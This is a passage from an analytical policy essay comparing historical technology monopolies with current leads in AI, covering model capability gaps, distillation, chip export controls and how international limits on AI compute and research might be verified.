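The United States chose to share its lead in communications satellites, on favourable terms. Congress set up a private company, Comsat, in 1962, and two years later Comsat and foreign telephone authorities founded Intelsat to run a single global system. The United States was the only Western country able to launch the satellites, but it needed partners because a transatlantic call needs a ground station and a telephone company at the other end.

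The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) required each member to pay a share of the estimated $200 million cost, and that share determined its votes. Comsat had 61 percent and managed the system. Britain had the next largest share, 8.4 percent, followed by France and West Germany with 6.1 percent each.

Comsat could carry routine votes alone as long as enough other members attended. On important matters, such as the type of satellite or the budget, a proposal needed the votes of Comsat, the largest member, plus another 12.5 points. Comsat therefore needed the support of at least two other members, and the others could not pass such proposals without it. If the members were still deadlocked after sixty days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points for some decisions. Britain had 8.4 points, so it and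 Comsat still could not settle those decisions alone.

The agreement also protected Comsat's majority as more countries joined. Every existing share would shrink to make room for the newcomers, but their original shares could never total more than 17 percent. Comsat would therefore keep at least 83 percent of its 61 percent share, or 50.6 percent of the total. In return, members could use inventions from Intelsat contracts without paying royalties, and firms in member countries got a fair chance at the work. Members had no right, however, to inventions concerning the rockets that launched the satellites.

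These terms were temporary, and the agreement required members to negotiate permanent ones. By the time they did, other countries had more experience and more traffic. Intelsat grew from 11 countries in 1964 to more than 80 by 1973, according to SNAC's *International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium*. The permanent agreement, published in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), took effect in February 1973. It tied each member's votes to its use of the system and capped them at 40 percent of the total. Comsat stayed on for a time as a hired manager, as COMSAT (1974) describes, and its share fell to about a quarter in the 1980s.

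The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and founded a rival organisation, Intersputnik. France and West Germany, both American allies, had built two communications satellites called Symphonie but had no rocket to launch them. The United States agreed to launch them only if the two countries did not use them commercially in competition with Intelsat. The satellites went up in 1974 and 1975 on those terms. The experience strengthened the European case for an independent rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979 and within a decade was carrying about half of the world's commercial satellites.

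Intelsat shows that a leader can use a temporary advantage to found an institution that outlasts the advantage. But it was an easier case than the Baruch Plan. Members had to buy a share in a useful service but didn't have to give up a weapon or admit inspectors, so joining required little trust.

### Armed drones

The United States first used an armed drone in combat in Afghanistan in October 2001, but then sold very few. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 agreement among supplier countries, were expected to refuse most exports of unmanned vehicles that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Its founders had nuclear missiles in mind, but the rule also covered the larger American drones. For years Washington allowed only Britain to buy armed Reapers. It approved arming Italy's in 2015.

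China had never joined the regime, and it began exporting armed drones around 2011. *Who's Prone to Drone?* (2022), by Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann, reports that only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011, and that most of the countries that acquired them over the next eight years bought from China. The buyers included Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, all of which had close military ties to the United States.

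Turkey asked for American armed drones but met resistance in Congress, so it built its own. The Bayraktar TB2 carries about 150 kilograms, well below the main payload threshold of the Missile Technology Control Regime, and costs far less than a Reaper. More than thirty countries have bought it. In 2020 the United States loosened its reading of the regime's rules and stopped almost automatically refusing to export slower drones. In 2025 it began to treat large drones more like crewed aircraft.

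The substitutes for American drones were often worse. Jordan bought Chinese CH-4s after Washington refused to sell it drones, and put them up for sale in 2019. The Pentagon's inspector general reported that year that only one of Iraq's more than ten CH-4s was fully ready to fly. Gilli and Gilli argued in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016) that advanced drones need satellite links, trained analysts and distant bases that few countries have. They seem to have been right about Reapers. But Azerbaijan did great damage to Armenian armour with the TB2 in 2020, and it didn't need a worldwide network because it was fighting next door.

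American limits on drone exports probably kept some Reapers out of some wars, but they did not keep armed drones scarce. The United States also gave up the influence a seller has over training, spare parts and permitted uses. It is harder to say how many buyers would have gone to China or Turkey anyway because their drones were cheaper and came with fewer conditions.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

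In the last case no country had a monopoly. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, found a simple way to move genes between organisms. They used an enzyme to cut out a piece of DNA and joined it to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply. The bacteria then copied the added DNA too. A competent laboratory could learn the method within months.

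Some biologists worried that a harmless gut bacterium might pick up a gene for a toxin or a tumour virus and escape. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments involving genes for toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and those involving DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, nobody broke the pause.

About 140 scientists from over a dozen countries met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide how recombinant DNA research should proceed. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger. Riskier work would need a more secure laboratory and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside it, and scientists would not attempt the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned this into binding rules for its grant holders in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years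 as experience suggested that the early fears were exaggerated.

Several things made this unusually easy. The pause lasted only about seven months and stopped a small part of the research. Most American laboratories in the field depended on federal grants. For a while, Cohen controlled a useful plasmid and sent it only to colleagues who agreed not to use it for certain risky experiments. The biologists also had a selfish reason to cooperate, because an accident might have brought much harsher laws.

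Their agreement did not bind governments. Soviet biologists came to Asilomar, but around the same time their government was secretly setting up Biopreparat, which later used genetic engineering to develop biological weapons. The organisers of the meeting had deliberately left such weapons off the agenda.

### What separates the cases

| Case | First holder and lead | Method of control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
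| Spinning machines | Britain; about 5 years for the jenny, 13 for the powered mill | Bans on emigration and export | Smuggling and foreign competitors; repeal in 1824 and 1843 |
| Cryptography | American and British agencies; 3 to 16 years, depending on the method | Secrecy, then export limits | Others found the methods; most limits ended in 2000 |
| Communications satellites | United States; about 10 years in geostationary orbit | Shared ownership on American terms | Most countries joined; Comsat lost its majority in 1973 |
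| Armed drones | United States; about 3 years | Refusal of most sales | China and Turkey supplied the market |
| Recombinant DNA | A few laboratories; months | Voluntary pause, then funders' rules | The pause held; work resumed with precautions |

Objects have not always been easier to control than ideas. Encryption spread because it was an idea, and spinning machines spread largely because a mechanic could carry the design in his head. Gene splicing was also close to being an idea, but its users controlled it for a while because they wanted to. Drones are objects, but a country with a decent aircraft industry can make a serviceable one from parts on the open market. A leader benefits more when the technology depends on a component that others cannot soon make, such as a large rocket or a good jet engine. The gas centrifuge looked like such a component until small teams learned to build it.

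Outsiders gained by cooperating in two of the cases. Intelsat's members got telephone circuits, contracts and a vote, and biologists who observed the pause kept their funding and avoided harsher laws. A Belgian machine maker or a foreign software firm got nothing for respecting the bans. The two cases with rewards went better, but the rewards don't explain the whole difference, because those cases were easier to begin with. Neither involved keeping a valuable weapon or industry from a rival.

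Refusing to share a technology encouraged substitutes in Belgium, in the foreign encryption industry, in Europe's rocket programme and in the drone factories of China and Turkey. The Intelsat case is the most informative because the same leader shared one technology, which its allies bought into, and withheld another, which they then built themselves. Some substitutes would have appeared anyway, because governments like to have their own industries. There is now a similar argument about American limits on AI chip exports. Substitutes can also take a long time to build. Europe flew its rocket fifteen years after Intelsat was founded, which may be long enough for a leader that only needs a delay.

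The British and American bans stopped working in practice as the technologies spread, before either government repealed them. Intelsat survived the spread of satellite technology, although the United States lost its majority. The biologists arranged their pause when nobody had an exclusive lead, since several laboratories could already do the forbidden experiments and more were learning how.

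## Who holds a lead in AI, and how fast does it shrink?

"The lead" in AI can mean four things. The best model is ahead of the next best, American developers are ahead of Chinese ones, and closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, are ahead of open-weight ones. A few firms that make advanced chips, or the machines for making them, are ahead of everybody else. The leads in models amount to months, while the lead in chipmaking has lasted years.

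### The best model and its nearest rival

No developer keeps the lead in AI for long. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many standard tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its data from late May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, and the best models from Google, Anthropic and Meta scored 156.6, 156.2 and 155.1. The top score had risen by about nine points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, so OpenAI's lead over Google equalled between two and three months of progress. Even that lead is uncertain, because the margins of error overlap. By November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

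The index covers only models with enough public test results, and companies sometimes hold back their best model, so the real lead could be longer than the published one.

### Closed and open-weight models

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models trail the best models overall. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

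That test favours open models. Because benchmark scores are uncertain, Epoch AI re-estimated them from many random samples of the results, and counted an open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. If the open model's best-estimate score has to be higher, the gap grows to six months. Epoch AI thinks even six months may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which developers cannot practise on.

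The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can hack into computer systems. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI tested two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (also called Zhipu). On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it only matched a model from seven months earlier, though AISI ran fewer of these tests and gives them less weight.

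Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer figure, from 16 October, of six to seven months. The top open model on its combined cyber score is GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. The two organisations used different tests, so the higher figure doesn't show that the gap has grown since July. About half a year is a reasonable working estimate of the gap in hacking ability, but there is less evidence about other dangerous skills.

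### American and Chinese developers

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between the United States and China looks similar to the gap between closed and open-weight models. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published in late 2026 by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a gap of six and a half months.

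The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI treated models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI fitted these values to results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models. By this measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, it was only about two months behind. Although CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, its figure is more believable than DeepSeek's because it fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing the results and some of the tests were private.

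Other reports describe the American lead over China as almost gone. MeriTalk reported that Stanford University's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" in April, with the top American model 2.7 percent ahead. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 percent.

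The Stanford percentage means very little, because it is calculated from scores on a scale with an arbitrary zero point. The scores come from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) lists the leading American model at 1,503 points and the leading Chinese one at 1,464. Adding 1,000 to every score would cut the gap to 1.6 percent without changing anything about the models. The meaningful figure is the 39-point difference, which means that voters would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time.

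The gap is much wider on CAISI's tests, where GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro on a similar scale. With that lead, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time. Casual conversations are easy for both models, so they don't show differences that appear on harder tasks.

The results for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, show how much the measured lead depends on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi had beaten the top American models at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described a test in which models were given 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. The strongest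 models turned about 20 of the flaws into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, while Kimi did not manage this with any of them.

Recent reports don't suggest that China is about to take the lead. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) wrote in late November that the gap could reach nine months.

### Keeping the best model for a few customers

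A company can create a small monopoly by limiting who can use its best model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only through its Project Glasswing programme. The programme let about a dozen partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than forty other organisations that maintain important software use the model to find and fix flaws. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, and the partners were to share what they learned. Epoch AI later combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and judged the model a major advance in writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a flaw.

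OpenAI restricted particular functions instead of the whole model. When it began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, the public version refused advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers could use the model's full cyber abilities. OpenAI planned to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

A monopoly in AI is easier to share than the atomic one was, because the holder can let others use the technology without giving them the means to copy it, and can cut them off later. AISI calls the interval before open models catch up a "preparation time", in which defenders can repair their systems before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards.

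Mythos Preview had a closed rival within weeks, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. AISI says both models brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By late July, four publicly released closed models had also finished it, and the best succeeded six or seven times out of ten.

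Kimi K3 finished the test once in ten attempts, about three and a half months after Mythos Preview. It was still weaker, reaching step 17 on average, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview. 80,000 Hours still expected in late 2026 that a Chinese model equal to Mythos Preview was months away. The test's simulated network had no active defenders, so finishing it doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

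Attackers may not need a model that matches the leader in everything. The time to prepare had already run out for one task by October, when Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them in an update.

### How followers catch up

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Some publish their methods, and researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them. Rivals can even learn where to look from the news that something works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that several laboratories followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

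Copying still takes time, because a follower has to work out which ideas matter and then train a new model. Training alone may take three months. Leaders also copy followers, especially when the followers publish their models. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copied ideas alone could make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, helps followers more than the leader, which has no better model to learn from. Distilling the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 takes only about 4 billion tokens, or fragments of text. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax, a Chinese company, may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling Claude at scale.

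A distilled model, which is trained on another model's outputs, can look closer to the original than it is. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3 percent on a mathematics benchmark and 71.5 percent on a set of hard science questions. A much smaller model distilled from it still scored 83.9 percent in mathematics, but only 33.8 percent in science. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not ten-fold. A leader has another reason to keep its strongest model from the public, since doing so can limit distillation.

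Theft can shorten a lead much more abruptly. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI hardware and software. Such secrets save a rival some research, but a rival that stole a model's parameters would have the finished model and need only enough chips to run it.

### Catching up with a tenth of the compute

Suppose a follower has a tenth of the compute that the leader used to train today's best model. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor *r* each year, the follower can match that model after *t* years, where *r*ᵗ = 10. So *t* = ln 10 / ln *r*.

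| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time to match today's best model |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years |
| 16-fold | 0.8 years |

Published estimates cover this whole range, partly because they measure different things. The 3-fold rate is close to a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI's researchers, who found that the compute needed to predict text at a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Higher rates tend to come from recent models and from benchmarks of reasoning or coding. Scores on those benchmarks also rise when a developer uses better data, distils a rival's model or prepares for the test itself, and these gains all appear in the calculation as a fall in the compute needed.

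The estimated rate also depends on which models are compared. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-V3 came 21 months after the original GPT-4 and beat it with about a sixth of the training compute, which implies that the compute needed falls nearly 3-fold a year. But the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet after only three months with about an eighth of the compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall several thousand-fold in a year. The difference in compute between R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly reflects how two companies worked at about the same time, or errors in the compute estimates, so it is weak evidence of how fast methods improve.

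In the table, the follower's compute is also fixed, and its target is a model that the leader will soon replace. If both sides' compute instead grows 4-fold a year, and the compute needed to match a given model falls 3-fold a year for both, their effective compute grows 12-fold a year. A follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute then matches today's best model in ln 10 / ln 12 years, or about 11 months, but the leader also advances during that time, so the follower stays about 11 months behind.

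80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. For that ratio, this version of the formula gives a lag of about 13 months, twice what researchers observe. Heffernan reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, also estimates a 13-month lead without distillation and thinks distillation closes about half of that gap. That is plausible, but copied ideas or benchmarks that understate the gap could also explain the difference, and the formula cannot show how much each contributes.

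Neither calculation includes the compute that laboratories use for experiments, which is more than they use for final training runs. Matching a model doesn't give a follower enough chips to run it for millions of users. A leader can also use its best models to speed up its research, which Epoch AI expects to matter more in the next few years. If it does, the lag could grow even while the compute gap stays the same.

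### Chips and export controls

Only a few firms can supply the most advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print their finest patterns. Nvidia has serious competition. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it develops with Google, which Epoch AI counts as equal to 2 million Nvidia H100s and double the previous quarter's total. But TSMC makes those chips too, so manufacturing remains a chokepoint.

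In October 2022 the United States began restricting the sale of advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. It tightened the rules a year later, and in December 2024 it extended them to the fast memory that AI chips need. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell EUV machines to China.

American policy on the chips themselves has been less steady. In 2025 the government stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, then allowed them again within months. That December President Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the stronger H200 if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. The Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case in January 2026, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits. According to Ahmed, Chinese firms had been able to use chips they could not buy by renting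 computing power, and Washington had tightened the rules on such rentals by November.

China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, has to use older machines that print the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and spoils more chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted the machine to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

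Chinese data centres are still far behind American ones in computing capacity. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's own chips, has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre.

It is harder to say how much of this gap the export controls caused. Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology, told a congressional committee in April that both the controls and a shortage of capital limit Chinese laboratories' compute. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that the largest American technology companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026 and China's about $102 billion. If a dollar bought the same computing power in both countries, the difference in spending alone would give the Americans a lead of about 7.5 to 1. The controls might then explain the remaining factor of about two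 in the 16-fold gap. This split is very rough, since Chinese firms may be spending less partly because they cannot buy the chips they want.

At the 12-fold annual growth rate used earlier, a control that doubled the compute gap would lengthen the lag by ln 2 / ln 12 years, or a little over three months. Anthropic claims that closing loopholes in the controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories and would benefit from both measures, but the lower end of its range is consistent with the 13-month estimate. The upper end would require a much larger compute gap or help from AI-driven research.

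Critics argue that the controls push China to build substitutes, as refusals to sell did with drones. Ahmed describes DeepSeek moving to Huawei chips, which suggests Huawei is gaining customers that might otherwise have bought from Nvidia. But China set up a large state fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the main controls, so it would probably have built substitutes anyway. Ahmed also writes that Chinese models may fall further behind, partly because Chinese chips and their software are immature.

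The substitutes have not yet made up for the chips that China cannot buy, and the controls have probably delayed its laboratories by at least a few months. How long this lasts depends heavily on China's access to chipmaking machines. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Why America Wins* that strictly enforcing the controls and extending them to key equipment and components could delay Chinese independence in chips until the late 2030s. The group agrees that China will be in a strong position if AI advances more slowly than it expects.

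## Which controls on AI depend on there being few holders?

Most proposals for international control of AI start with chips. Training a leading model still takes many thousands of specialised chips, which fill large buildings and use a great deal of electricity. Inspectors therefore have a better chance of finding them than of finding a new training method, which may fill only a few pages, or a dataset, which anyone can copy.

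*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors have to check both that the declared uses of chips follow the rules and that nobody is using other chips in secret. A government that wants to cheat will evade whichever check is easier, so thorough inspection of declared data centres achieves little if the government can hide another one.

Which holders to count depends on the control. A chip register depends mainly on how many companies make chips. Keeping a model secret depends on how many others have one just as good.

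### Registering the chips

A register would list who owns each advanced AI chip and where it is. Each chip would have an identifier that is hard to fake, and owners would report when they sold, moved or scrapped it. Inspectors could visit a data centre, choose identifiers at random and ask to see those chips.

Inspecting a random sample of registered chips works well for detecting secret transfers, but it cannot find chips that were never registered. Suppose a company has registered 100,000 chips and secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. An inspector who checks 300 at random has a 95 percent chance of choosing at least one that is missing, because 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

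Inspectors could start monitoring new chips at the factory. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how they might do this with methods borrowed from nuclear inspection: putting instruments on chipmaking machines to count their output, searching shipments at the factory gate and tracking purchases of materials. There are few factories to watch while TSMC makes nearly all of these chips. Each new chipmaker would add more, possibly in a country that refuses inspectors. This control therefore depends much more on the number of chipmakers than on the number of companies that train models.

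Chips sold before the register begins are harder to count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would have inspectors collect several years of sales records from chipmakers and distributors. Inspectors would then use satellite images, electricity data and visits to look for chips missing from those records. Even a secret government programme has probably bought its chips from a supplier that kept records. But because chips can be resold or smuggled, a record of the first sale may not show who has them now, which leaves the baseline uncertain.

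Unlike plutonium, chips soon wear out or become obsolete. If the register covered all new chips from a certain date, old counting errors would matter less each year. A late start would therefore do some lasting damage, but probably less than with nuclear material.

### What a 1 percent gap could hide

Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 had about as much computing power as 15 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. The total has grown quickly since then, so suppose the world now has the equivalent of 30 million. The estimated number of hidden chips rises or falls in proportion to this assumption.

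An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, each chip would perform about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days.

| Share of chips missing from the register | Hidden chips, in H100 equivalents | Operations in 90 days | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300,000 | 9.3 × 10²⁶ | 23 hours |
| 0.1% | 30,000 | 9.3 × 10²⁵ | 10 days |
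| 0.01% | 3,000 | 9.3 × 10²⁴ | 96 days |

Regulatory proposals often use 10²⁵ operations as a threshold for closer scrutiny, according to Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. Outside researchers estimate that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twice that many. A secret project with 1 percent of the world's chips could repeat that training in two days. To rule out a secret run of 10²⁵ operations within three months, the register could miss at most about one chip in 10,000.

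Many of the chips missing from the register, though, might be broken, recorded under the wrong owner or scattered among small users rather than gathered in a secret data centre. Running 300,000 H100s together would also take roughly 400 megawatts of power, including cooling and other equipment. Newer chips would need less power for the same work, but satellite images and electricity records would still have a good chance of revealing the site.

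A site with 3,000 H100s would need about 4 megawatts and could fit into an ordinary warehouse. The register therefore matters most for sites of this size, and its errors would have to be smallest there. Developers are also getting better at splitting a training run among several places, so a cheat could use several small sites instead of one large one.

### Inspecting data centres and limiting training runs

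Finding a data centre doesn't show what its chips are doing. Governments could agree to cap the number of operations in any training run, or require developers to declare large runs in advance. Daley examines the second, weaker rule in an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Under it, both countries could go on developing AI, but each would have less reason to fear a surprise from the other.

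Baker and colleagues describe several ways to check such declarations. Network taps could record a random sample of the data passing between chips. Power meters could show whether the declared work accounts for the electricity used. Inspectors could repeat randomly chosen parts of a training run to see whether they get the same results, although a developer might be able to fake results that pass this test. The chips themselves could also produce a signed record of what they had run.

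All these methods face the transparency-security trade-off, because a company's model and training code are among its most valuable secrets. One answer is to analyse the data on computers that both sides have secured and that release only a result, such as "pass" or "fail". The scanner at the Soviet missile factory worked on the same principle. Daley warns that progress on one part of this problem can make another part worse. Better software may detect more cheating, for example, but may also let inspectors infer more secrets from the same data.

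More developers and data centres would mean more inspections, which governments could handle by hiring more inspectors. Governments would find it harder to bring in every country with a large stock of chips, and a company could rent computing power in any that stayed out.

Falling compute needs are a more serious threat to a limit on training. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁵ operations to train today, and the compute needed for the same ability falls 3-fold or 6-fold a year. Published estimates include both rates. The table shows how many H100s could train the model in 90 days:

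| Years from now | If the compute needed falls 3-fold a year | If it falls 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| 2 | 360 | 90 |
| 4 | 40 | 2 or 3 |

Baker and colleagues designed their methods for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. On these assumptions, a project to build the dangerous model would fall below that scale within about a year. The last row is the least certain, since nobody knows whether the trend would continue that far.

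A regulator could keep lowering the compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission change its thresholds without a vote of the full Parliament, and Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering a threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before. But each reduction would subject more universities and small companies to the rules, and eventually inspectors would have to examine people's home computers.

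Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably cannot permanently stop a given ability from spreading. They think it could cover frontier models, giving governments time to prepare before the same abilities spread. On this view, a compute limit is useful even if it lasts only a few years, though that would be far from enough for someone who wants a permanent ban.

### Secret weights and conditions on access

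A model's trained parameters are called its weights. A trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fill one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. To keep its weights secret, a company can encrypt them, limit which employees have access and restrict how much data leaves its computers. Aaron Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, thinks company security is unlikely to withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

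A company that keeps its model's weights private can set conditions for customers who use the model over the internet. It can check who they are, refuse dangerous requests and close the account of anyone who breaks the rules. An auditor could verify that the company is enforcing these conditions by inspecting its records and sending test requests.

These conditions stop working once customers can get an equally capable model elsewhere. A second closed model weakens them only somewhat if its owner enforces similar rules, though either company might relax its rules to win customers. A model with published weights weakens them far more, because users can train it further to remove its safeguards. Open-weight models are about half a year behind closed ones, so conditions on a new ability may hold for roughly that long.

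Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall them. The developer can delete the original file and a court can order websites to remove their copies, but copies on private computers will still work. Even if every government later agreed that publication was a mistake, they could not find every copy. This is the clearest case in AI of a control that is lost once the technology spreads, and a single company can cause it without consulting anyone.

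Governments could still limit how widely people use a published model. A trillion-parameter model needs a server with around eight or more high-end chips to run well, so running thousands of copies at once would require a data centre. Scher discusses chips that run only approved models, but the closest precedent, software meant to stop people copying films and music, has a poor record. Defenders can also fix the weaknesses that a known model can exploit, so a published model may become less dangerous over time even though it remains available.

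### Limits on research

If dangerous training needs less compute every year, governments might want to restrict the research that makes it more efficient. Scher lists 28 measures that could support such restrictions, including rewards for whistleblowers, automated checks of training code and undercover operations, but doesn't try to decide which research governments should ban. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligence.

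Small experiments are very difficult to detect. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett, which found that researchers had developed about half of the methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small.

Many ideas that succeed in a small experiment fail in a large model, so researchers need more chips to find out which ones still work. Inspectors could therefore review the code of large training runs for methods that were unknown before the ban. A secret group might invent a method on a few chips, but it would risk exposure when it tried to use the method in a monitored data centre. This check fails if the group has its own large secret data centre, which is why Scher regards such sites as the hardest problem.

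The small number of experts helps inspectors for now. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier AI research. Inspectors could interview many of them, and some might report a secret project. Scher guesses that making this research a crime would cut the total research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but he calls this figure speculative.

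If AI systems could do the research themselves, a secret project would need chips and a copy of a capable model, but hardly any experts who might reveal it. Once such a model was openly available, limits on research would be much harder to enforce. Monitoring machines raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, but it works only if inspectors can find the machines.

Companies can also keep their current algorithms and data secret. Scher thinks this would delay forbidden projects at first but would give no lasting assurance that they weren't progressing. A useful algorithm may be small enough for an employee to remember and repeat. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, expects important AI ideas to leak even under security as strict as wartime Los Alamos's. Withholding methods is therefore more useful for extending a lead by a few months than for sustaining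 a lasting agreement.

### Controls that work with many developers

Some controls apply however many companies can build a powerful model. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest making sellers of computing power check who their customers are, as banks do. If this covered the large cloud companies, which rent out data-centre capacity, they could report anyone who wanted thousands of chips for a suspicious purpose. The rule would work equally well with one developer or fifty, as long as they rented their chips, but it would not reach a government or company with its own data centre.

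Other controls target the harm someone might do with AI. A person who used AI to plan a biological attack might still need to order DNA, and the companies that make it can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check the buyer. Many large suppliers already do so voluntarily. But in 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. The team then worked with suppliers to improve the software.

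Liability depends even less on the number of developers. A court can make a hospital or a bank pay for harm done by an AI system it deployed, whether it bought the system from the leading company or downloaded it for free. This gives businesses a reason to be careful, but it won't deter a foreign intelligence service or a criminal the police cannot identify.

Cloud rules and DNA screening do need concentration among suppliers, since they work best while most customers depend on a few of them. Screening would weaken if small laboratories could make long stretches of DNA on their own machines. But the suppliers can remain few after AI models have spread, so governments don't have to adopt these controls while someone has a monopoly in AI.

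### How far the nuclear comparison goes

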